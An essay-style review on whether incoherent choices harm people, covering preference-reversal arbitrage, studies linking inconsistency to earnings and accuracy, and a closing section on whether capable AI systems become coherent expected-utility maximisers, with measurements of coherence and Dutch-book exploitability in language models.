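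Carvalho and colleagues report in a footnote that among their participants, too, more consistent people had more assets. This is the closest thing to a replication of the Dutch result, though they don't say how strong the link was. They see no conflict with their main finding, because they tested only whether money affects decisions, not whether decisions affect wealth.

If wealth does explain the Dutch link, scarcity is probably not the mechanism. The median Dutch household had €93,000, and the main regression left out households with negative wealth, so most of the people in it were not struggling to pay for food or repay a moneylender. Wealth would have to make people more consistent in some slower way, such as by giving them practice with investments. A good test would measure consistency several years after people became richer by chance, for example by winning a lottery. It would need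 about 15,000 people, split into two equal groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 points when scores have a standard deviation of 13.

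## The search for evidence that incoherence costs anything

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for published evidence that incoherence leaves people worse off and found very little. Where losses did appear, people soon learned to avoid them. Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence is a poor general standard of rationality, and that researchers should judge decisions by how well they work out in the real world.

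### Four searches and a survey

Arkes and colleagues searched a large database of academic publications for four kinds of incoherence.

| Kind of incoherence | Publications found | Evidence of a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intransitive preferences | 107 | Nobody whom a trader had continually exploited |
| Preference reversals (choosing one option but pricing another higher) | 1,036 | Four studies tested for costs |
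| Framing effects | 11, plus 237 that cited a review of framing | Only indirect |
| Switching between two options when a third appears or disappears | 200 | None |

These counts include studies in which nobody looked for a cost. Arkes and colleagues don't say how many of the 107 articles on intransitive preferences describe an attempt to exploit anyone. If few do, it isn't surprising that none reports a victim.

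In research on framing, the closest thing to evidence of harm came from negotiation exercises. Students who saw the negotiation in terms of possible gains usually reached more agreements than those who saw it in terms of losses, and in some business courses the number of agreements could affect their grade. But the loss framing sometimes led to higher joint profits, so it isn't clear which group was harmed.

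In October 2011, one of the three also emailed about 1,000 researchers to ask for cases in which incoherence had made people less rich, less healthy or less accurate. Those who replied named ten studies, and Arkes and colleagues thought only one deserved a closer look. They set aside the 2005 study of decision-making competence in young men because it hadn't linked incoherence itself to bad outcomes. That was fair, since much of the study's test measures other skills.

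In the remaining study, people making imaginary bets treated two events as more likely to happen together than one of them was to happen at all. An earlier experiment by Tversky and Kahneman found something similar with real money. Preferring the combined bet for the same prize is a dominated choice. Arkes and colleagues accept that these two studies come closest to showing a cost, but object that neither tested whether the mistake would survive arbitrage, meaning trades designed to profit from it. That test is too strict, because someone who takes the worse bet even once has already given up some chance of winning.

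### A round of arbitrage

Preference reversals are the only kind of incoherence in the table that researchers have clearly tried to exploit. In a classic pair of lotteries from 1971, lottery A gives a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1. Lottery B gives an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. The two lotteries are worth almost the same on average ($3.86 and $3.85). Many people would rather play A but put a higher price on B.

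Arkes and colleagues show how a trader could profit from a similar reversal, such as when someone prefers A to B but values A at $3 and B at $5.

| Trade | Why the person accepts | Cash afterwards | Ticket held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $2 | None |
| Buys B for $5 | Values B at $5 | −$3 | B |
| Swaps B for A | Prefers A | −$3 | A |
| Sells A for $3 | Values A at $3 | $0 | None |

The person has lost $2, the gap between their two prices. Without a trader, the reversal would have cost them almost nothing, because the lotteries are worth about the same.

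The person in the example might refuse the first trade, though. The $5 is the lowest price at which they would sell B, and because of the endowment effect, they might not pay that much to buy it.

When researchers ran such trades for real, most people soon stopped reversing. In *Rationality Spillovers*, Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2001) started with a reversal rate of 33%. According to Arkes and colleagues, the rate fell by half after three rounds of arbitrage and to below 5% after nine. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) counted 39 reversals before arbitrage and 5 after at most two transactions. In a group with no limit on transactions, the number fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, only 2 of 54 people still reversed after three rounds. The exception is a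 1985 experiment by Joyce Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, in which arbitrage cut the average cost of a reversal by 39% but did not make reversals less frequent.

People quickly learned to change their answers, but they lost money to arbitrage until they did. At $2 a cycle, someone who needed three cycles to learn would have lost $6. These experiments are therefore poor evidence that incoherence costs nothing.

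In experiments without arbitrage, the results are mixed. Some researchers found that reversals became rarer when people took part in repeated auctions. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference reversals and disparities between willingness to pay and willingness to accept*, found that reversals were no less frequent after six rounds of a market with real money. They also warn that some of the evidence for fading reversals comes from experiments that imposed losses through arbitrage.

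Outside the laboratory, people rarely get such clear and immediate feedback. An employee in a dominated health plan pays a little more every month, and nobody points out the loss.

### Do inconsistent people earn more?

Berg, Eckel and Johnson (2010), in *Inconsistency Pays?*, go further than Arkes and colleagues and report that inconsistent people earned more. They gave 881 Canadians 72 choices, 40 about earlier and later payments and 32 about risk.

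In the questions about time, people chose between $65 and a larger sum a month or a year later. The researchers varied when the $65 would arrive, from the same day to a year away. They counted 758 of the 881 people as time-inconsistent because their willingness to wait changed with that date. They also counted 553 people as violating expected utility theory.

Time-inconsistent people earned $213 more than consistent ones, and people who violated expected utility theory earned $112 more than those who didn't. The sample averaged $4,574, and the gap between the highest and lowest earners was $1,159. These amounts are totals over all 72 questions, and no one was actually paid them.

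Luck can't explain the difference, because the researchers valued each gamble at its average payoff rather than its outcome. Risk-taking explains part of it, because people who violated expected utility theory took more risk, which usually raises the average payoff. With both kinds of inconsistency in the same regression, controlling for risk reduced the advantage of people who violated the theory from $97 to $57, and adding controls for personal characteristics reduced it to $47. The advantage of time-inconsistent people stayed at about $197.

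Patience probably explains most of that. Berg and colleagues converted later payments to present values at 5% a year, while the questions offered returns of 5% to 200% a year for waiting. So waiting never lowered a person's total and nearly always raised it. The table shows what three imaginary people would earn on the 20 questions with a one-year wait.

| Choices | Time-consistent? | Measured earnings |
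|---|---|---|
| Always takes the $65 | Yes | $1,283 |
| Waits only when the $65 is itself a year away | No | $1,490 |
| Always waits | Yes | $2,139 |

The inconsistent person earns more than the impatient one but much less than the patient one, who is perfectly consistent. Inconsistency looks profitable in this sample because many of the consistent people were impatient. For example, the researchers compared people's answers when the $65 was available immediately with their answers when it was a year away, both with a one-month wait. Of those who answered the same way both times, 36% always took the $65 and 23% always waited. Of those who changed their answers, 42.5% always waited when the $65 was a year away.

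Berg and colleagues point out this pattern, but they control only for risk and personal characteristics, not for patience. They also find that time-inconsistent people earned about $15 more on the risk questions, where patience shouldn't matter. Perhaps some people always chose the safe or immediate option, which would make them look consistent and earn them less on both kinds of question.

The measure of earnings is also debatable. Someone repaying a credit card at 23% interest would be right to turn down a 20% return for waiting, but the measure counts this as a loss.

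Most of these people may not have been incoherent. To identify violations of expected utility theory, the researchers relied mainly on two questions. One offered a choice between $60 for sure and an even chance of $120 or nothing, and the other offered a choice between $60 for sure and an even chance of $80 or $40. Someone who takes the sure $60 in the first and gambles in the second may like small risks and dislike large ones, which is a stable preference. Time-inconsistent answers, such as those showing present bias, can also fit a stable ranking.

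Six months later, 156 people answered all 72 questions again. Berg and colleagues report that the median person changed 57.5 answers and that people near this median earned the most. But all except one of the questions had only two options, so even someone answering at random would have changed only about 36 answers. The reported figure looks more like the number of answers that stayed the same. In any case, the link with earnings was not significant once the regression included risk and the other two kinds of inconsistency.

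Berg and colleagues are right that consistency isn't always worth keeping. An impatient person who starts saving for the future shouldn't go back to spending everything on payday just to be consistent. But this example shows only that becoming more patient can benefit people, and it is little evidence about whether contradictory choices do.

One of Berg and colleagues' own examples shows that changing one's mind can be expensive. About 500,000 American men have a vasectomy each year, and nearly 10% later have it reversed, at a cost of $5,000 to $15,000. Berg and colleagues note that men who can afford this are hardly economic failures, but these men still paid for two operations that cancel out. Whether that is incoherent depends on why they changed their minds, since a man who has remarried may have had good reasons both times.

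### Economists and a cancer test

Incoherent beliefs might also harm people if they tend to be inaccurate. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested this with a survey of 133 people, nearly all of them economists, at the American Economic Association's annual meeting. They asked about the PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer.

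The interviewer said that 5% of men in their fifties without symptoms test positive and that 2.5% have cancer. Respondents then estimated two probabilities: that a man who tests positive has cancer, and that a man with cancer tests positive. Multiplying the first by 5% and multiplying the second by 2.5% should both give the share of all men who have cancer and test positive, so the first estimate should be exactly half the second. For example, 30% and 60% are consistent, and so are 10% and 20%.

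Only 24 people gave perfectly consistent answers. Another 36 said that a man who tests positive is more than 50% likely to have cancer. That is impossible given the figures they had just heard. If 5% of men test positive and 2.5% have cancer, at most half of those who test positive can have it.

To measure accuracy, the researchers also asked what share of American men are diagnosed with prostate cancer in their lifetime (17.7% according to published estimates) and what share die of it (2.8%). The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04, and the perfectly consistent respondents were, if anything, slightly less accurate than the others. Arkes and colleagues describe the correlation as "precisely zero", but with 125 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.13.

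The weak link isn't surprising, because the two measures test different things. Someone can be good at combining percentages without knowing how many men die of prostate cancer. The researchers used separate questions so that one measure wouldn't automatically affect the other. If both measures had used the same questions, accurate answers would always have been consistent. The published answers to the first pair are 34% and 68%, so anyone who got both right would also have passed the consistency test. But someone who answered 10% and 20% would have passed too, even though both answers are far too low.

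Inconsistency also didn't predict whether men had taken the PSA test themselves. Advice from doctors and relatives mattered more. If people don't base a decision on their own probability estimates, incoherence in those estimates can't do much harm. The study didn't measure whether anyone was worse off for having or avoiding the test.

### Good rules that lead to incoherent choices

The sceptics also have theoretical reasons to expect successful people and animals to be incoherent. Arkes and colleagues take one example from the biologists Houston, McNamara and Steer. An animal has to survive the winter by foraging in one of two patches at a time. It uses one unit of energy per period, can store up to 40, and dies if it runs out.

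| Patch | Chance of finding two units | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | None |
| B | 55% | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | 75% | 1 in 100,000 |

When its reserves are between 15 and 38, the animal is most likely to survive if it chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C. These choices look like the circular preference for tea, coffee and juice that makes a money pump possible.

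The pattern makes sense if the same two patches stay available all winter. On average, patch A only replaces the energy the animal uses, while B adds 0.1 units per period and C adds 0.5. With A and C to choose from, the animal can stay safely in A and switch to C if its reserves run low. With A and B, rebuilding its reserves would take five times as long, so it has to switch to B much earlier.

The animal therefore has one stable goal, and its choices look circular only because the description of each patch leaves out what the animal can fall back on. An animal that chose by a single ranking of the patches would be more likely to die. But this is a reason for researchers to be careful about how they describe options, not evidence that contradictory goals help.

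Arkes and colleagues give another, similar example, adapted from the economist Amartya Sen. A polite dinner guest takes an apple when there are two in the basket but takes nothing when there is only one. They accept that the guest is consistently following a rule of leaving the last apple for someone else.

The philosopher David Thorstad describes a more genuine conflict in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. Suppose a car buyer cares most about price and then about safety. If they always buy the cheapest car, their choices will be consistent, but they might accept a much less safe car to save $10. A better rule is to choose the safer car when prices differ by less than $1,000, and the cheaper one otherwise.

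| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

The better rule produces a cycle. The buyer picks A over B and B over C because in each pair the first option is safer and the prices are close. But A costs $1,200 more than C, so the buyer picks C over A.

The cycle could change what someone buys. If all three cars are for sale, the rule eliminates A because it costs over $1,000 more than C, and the buyer takes B. Without C, they would have taken A. A third rule, which values safety at a fixed $600 a star, avoids this problem because it ranks the cars A, B, C whichever ones are for sale. Coherence and good decisions conflict here only if the buyer finds this calculation too difficult. It is easy with two features and three cars, but much harder with 20 features and 50 cars. Thorstad is writing about people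 with limited time and ability, and he claims only that the conflict is common.

He also argues that people do better with several methods for making decisions, because no simple method works in every situation. But different methods can give different answers to the same problem, so a person with more methods has more chances to contradict themselves.

Arkes and colleagues add that nobody could check all their beliefs for contradictions. Someone with 20 beliefs about each of 150 acquaintances would have 4,498,500 pairs to compare. At one second per pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years the researchers report. Their conclusion still holds because three beliefs can conflict even when no two of them do, so checking pairs isn't enough. Perfect coherence is therefore unattainable, but people might still benefit from being more coherent than they are.

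### What the searches missed

Arkes and colleagues searched for terms such as "money pump", "preference reversal" and "descriptive invariance", but not for "revealed preference" or "dominated choice", the terms economists use in much of the research that links choices to money. They cite neither the Dutch study that found more wealth among consistent choosers nor any study of dominated health plans.

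The Dutch result is close to the evidence requested in the 2011 email, although it doesn't show that incoherence was the cause. The health plan studies show a clear loss but don't show that the choices were incoherent. Including both would have made the review more complete without refuting it.

Arkes and colleagues also stress that a lack of evidence for costs isn't evidence that there are none. They suggest that so few studies exist because many researchers may think the costs are too obvious to need testing, and others may have looked for costs, found none and been unable to publish. Only four of the 1,036 publications on preference reversals tested for costs, so the rest aren't evidence either way.

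People may also avoid losses by planning around their inconsistency. Berg and colleagues mention a study by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in which time-inconsistent bank customers in the Philippines were especially likely to choose a savings account that restricted access to their money, even though it paid the same interest as an ordinary one. These customers gave up some flexibility to protect themselves from their future choices. That loss resulted from their inconsistency but wouldn't appear in their bank records.

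## What successful but inconsistent people imply for artificial agents

Some researchers predict that advanced AI systems will come to act as if they maximise expected utility. They argue that contradictory choices lose a system things it values, so a capable system will stop making them. Many people succeed despite making contradictory choices, which is a problem for this argument.

### The argument and its critics

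The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a well-known version of the money pump, which appears in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*: someone with circular preferences among three cities will waste a lot of money on taxi rides. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An incoherent agent will accept a dominated outcome if someone offers it the right series of choices.
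2. Such losses are large enough to matter in practice.
3. Training, competition or self-correction removes whatever costs the agent something.
4. So capable agents come close to maximising expected utility.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes the first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He argues that no theorem shows that every agent who fails to maximise expected utility is open to dominated outcomes. The usual theorems assume complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

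Suppose an agent can't rank a job in Paris against a job in Tokyo, whether or not the Paris job comes with a €100 bonus. It might swap Paris with the bonus for Tokyo, then Tokyo for Paris without the bonus, and so lose €100. It can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness, the requirement that an agent be able to compare any two options.

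The AI researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that coherence alone rules out no behaviour, including behaviour with no recognisable goal. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that ranks exactly those twitches above everything else.

Katja Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that an agent that keeps resolving conflicts among its preferences will tend to become more goal-directed, even if logic doesn't require it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this tendency applies only to creatures with preferences that their own choices can thwart.

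### The premise that people test

The human evidence bears mainly on the second premise. Inconsistency seems to cost food shoppers very little, and the larger losses, such as those from choosing dominated health plans, often come from choices that may be consistent. A capable agent can therefore choose inconsistently for decades without much harm, at least in the conditions people live in.

Evidence from people is less informative about the third premise. Their preference reversals fade when a trader exploits them, but they can stay in dominated health plans for years.

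### What researchers have measured in language models

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, like the earlier pair of bets on a car accident. The researchers gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session, then computed the largest profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers.

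In one case, a model gave a stock a 40% chance of landing in one range and a 38.33% chance of landing in the neighbouring range, but an 81.67% chance of landing in the two ranges combined. A trader who splits a $1 stake equally among the three bets, buying the first two and selling the combined one, makes about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent forecaster even though it is much less capable than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

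The results are somewhat different when models choose between tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then work on the one they chose. "Preference" here means only a disposition to choose. When the tasks were answering questions, more capable models had fewer preference cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle.

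Some of the less coherent models favoured whichever option appeared in a certain position. Excluding the models that did this most, the correlation was −0.60, and for professional tasks it was only −0.25 and not significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include all the models, because a cycle of preferences is incoherent whatever causes it.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues make the best-known claim that coherence grows with scale. They asked models to choose between described outcomes and found that the chance of a preference cycle fell below 1% in the largest models. A utility function also predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices.

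Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with a harder task. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, the 16 model configurations met this standard in only 59.5% of comparisons, although they nearly always picked the better of two versions when shown both side by side.

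Reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.4's score from 41% to 59%, but the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini reached 74%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80%. That score may be misleadingly high, because its choices varied little between versions, and a model that ignored the differences would pass every time.

The contradictions don't seem to be only random errors. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether a single ranking plus independent random errors could explain them, and rejected that explanation for every model and dataset. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster found that models' investment choices were almost perfectly transitive but changed with the order of the options.

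A model may also rank outcomes coherently without that ranking guiding what it does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), Zhou and Ackerman fitted utility functions that predicted about 94% of new choices. But when they used the outcomes a model preferred as incentives, its performance did not reliably improve.

A high consistency score can mean little. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5, a far less capable model than current ones, divided budgets between two goods. Its average consistency score (CCEI) was above 0.997, better than people in similar experiments. Andrews notes that the test used few budgets, and that later work found lower consistency when the prompt gave a model an expert role.

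### Are more capable systems a "hot mess"?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023 that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. He asked one group of people to rank animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This pattern may come more from what the judges knew than from how the entities behave, since people know far more about the contradictions of a famous person than about those of an ant.

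In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used measurements instead of opinions. They ran models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, many times on the same questions and split the models' errors into bias, the error in a model's average answer, and variance, the error from answers that change between runs. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

This share rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In the Qwen3 family, larger models had a lower share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share tended to rise with size, but this trend was noisy. Small models trained to imitate an optimiser showed a similar pattern. As their size increased, they learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it steadily.

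The share of a model's error due to variance can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias falls from 30 to 10 and variance from 10 to 8, for example, that share rises from 25% to 44%.

Error-incoherence also differs from contradictory preferences or beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times. It gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions, but its answers to different questions contradicted each other. Hägele and colleagues' results therefore don't show whether capable agents will have a stable ranking, but they suggest that training a system to pursue a goal won't automatically make it pursue that goal steadily through a long task.

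### Do consistent models perform better?

Consistency does correlate with accuracy in forecasting. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, the rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.91. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found the same with older models, with correlations above 0.9 for some kinds of consistency.

General ability could produce this link, as it could among the Dutch households, but researchers can change a model's consistency directly. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that removes contradictions by adjusting a model's answers to related questions. Its forecasts became more consistent on the checks it targeted but not on others, and they did not become more accurate.

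*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends a proof that moving incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set always improves their Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes. But the guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If a model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 55%, the nearest coherent answers are 47.5% and 52.5%. This change improves the Brier score by about 0.0006, whereas the models Andrews and Sarkar tested had scores of around 0.2. A small contradiction may therefore do a forecaster almost no harm unless someone bets against it.

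### How machines differ from people

**Number and speed of decisions.** In the earlier example of random slips, a person lost at most 28 cents per choice on average. An AI system that made 10 million such choices could lose up to €2.8 million. This is no larger as a share of the money at stake, but the total can justify a repair. Spending €10,000 to find and fix the cause would not be worthwhile for one shopper, but it would be cheap for the system's owner. Scale therefore strengthens the third premise as well as the second.

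People's errors partly cancel out because different people make different mistakes, but copies of one model can all make the same mistake. Because GPT-OSS-120B repeated most of its answers exactly, averaging five answers made its forecasts only slightly more coherent. A trader who finds a profitable contradiction in one copy could exploit it in every copy, though the developer could also correct every copy at once. Errors that vary between runs are easier to reduce. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging many answers reduced them as theory predicts, but an agent acting in the world often can't repeat an action and average the results.

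Few traders could question a shopper thousands of times to find inconsistencies to exploit, but an adversary with access to a model can do this cheaply, and a model that keeps no memory between chats has no record of the earlier questions. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gives an example from Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate chats, the model put a 60% chance on Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbas at the end of October 2026, and an 80% chance on its controlling at least 75%, even though the second outcome implies the first. If the model bet at those odds, a trader could buy a $1 bet on the first outcome for 60 cents, sell one on the second for 80 cents, and make at least 20 cents.

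An adversary can also make the contradictions worse. Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant remarks, such as an admittedly uninformed guess of 70%, could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. But when they asked all 14 questions about a stock together, the incoherence almost vanished. An agent that checked new answers against its earlier ones might therefore avoid many losses.

That is harder when an agent consists of several models. In *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026), separate components put the probabilities of the three possible party outcomes of New York's 2026 election for governor at 83%, 26% and 24%, which add up to 133%. Dragonevskiy notes that testing a large set of beliefs for full coherence is NP-complete, so no agent can check everything.

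Institutions protect people from some losses. The company with 48 health plans put existing employees who made no choice into the cheapest one. Banks limit overdrafts, and courts can cancel fraudulent contracts. An AI agent with a payment account has such protection only if its owner or the law provides it. But an owner can restrict an agent more tightly than anyone could restrict a person, such as by requiring approval for every purchase over $50. Such limits would keep losses small and also weaken the pressure that is supposed to make the agent coherent.

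The third premise requires losses to feed back into training. If an agent overpays for a flight, its user loses the money, and the model changes only if its developer trains on that mistake. Dragonevskiy argues that the basic training of language models, which rewards them for predicting text, doesn't penalise some contradictions.

Suppose two writers each wrote half of a model's training text. The first, who always asserts a certain claim, wrote 80% of the formal text. The second, who always denies it, wrote 80% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim an 80% chance when asked formally and 20% when asked casually. If the model trades at those odds, a trader can buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents and sell it back for 80. More data or a larger model won't help, because these answers are already the best predictions of the text.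 Style is evidence of who wrote the training text, but a user's choice of style isn't evidence of whether the claim is true.

Later training can have the opposite effect. Standard methods that use human feedback give each answer a single score, so the rewards themselves can't be circular. Some newer methods don't assume a single score, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no study has run GARP tests on models trained with them. Andrews cites a study by Chandak and colleagues in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts also reduced its contradictions, although it wasn't trained to reduce them. This result is the best support here for the third premise.

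Developers can also train for consistency directly. Dragonevskiy trained small models against an adversary that looked for profitable bets. This cut the profit from contradictory answers about a statement and its negation by a factor of roughly 100, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. A model can avoid these contradictions by giving every statement a 50% chance, for instance. Adding a reward for well-calibrated answers fixed this without reducing accuracy on other tasks. In a larger model, the contradictions nearly disappeared, but partly because the model was almost certain of most of its answers, whether or not it had good reason to be.
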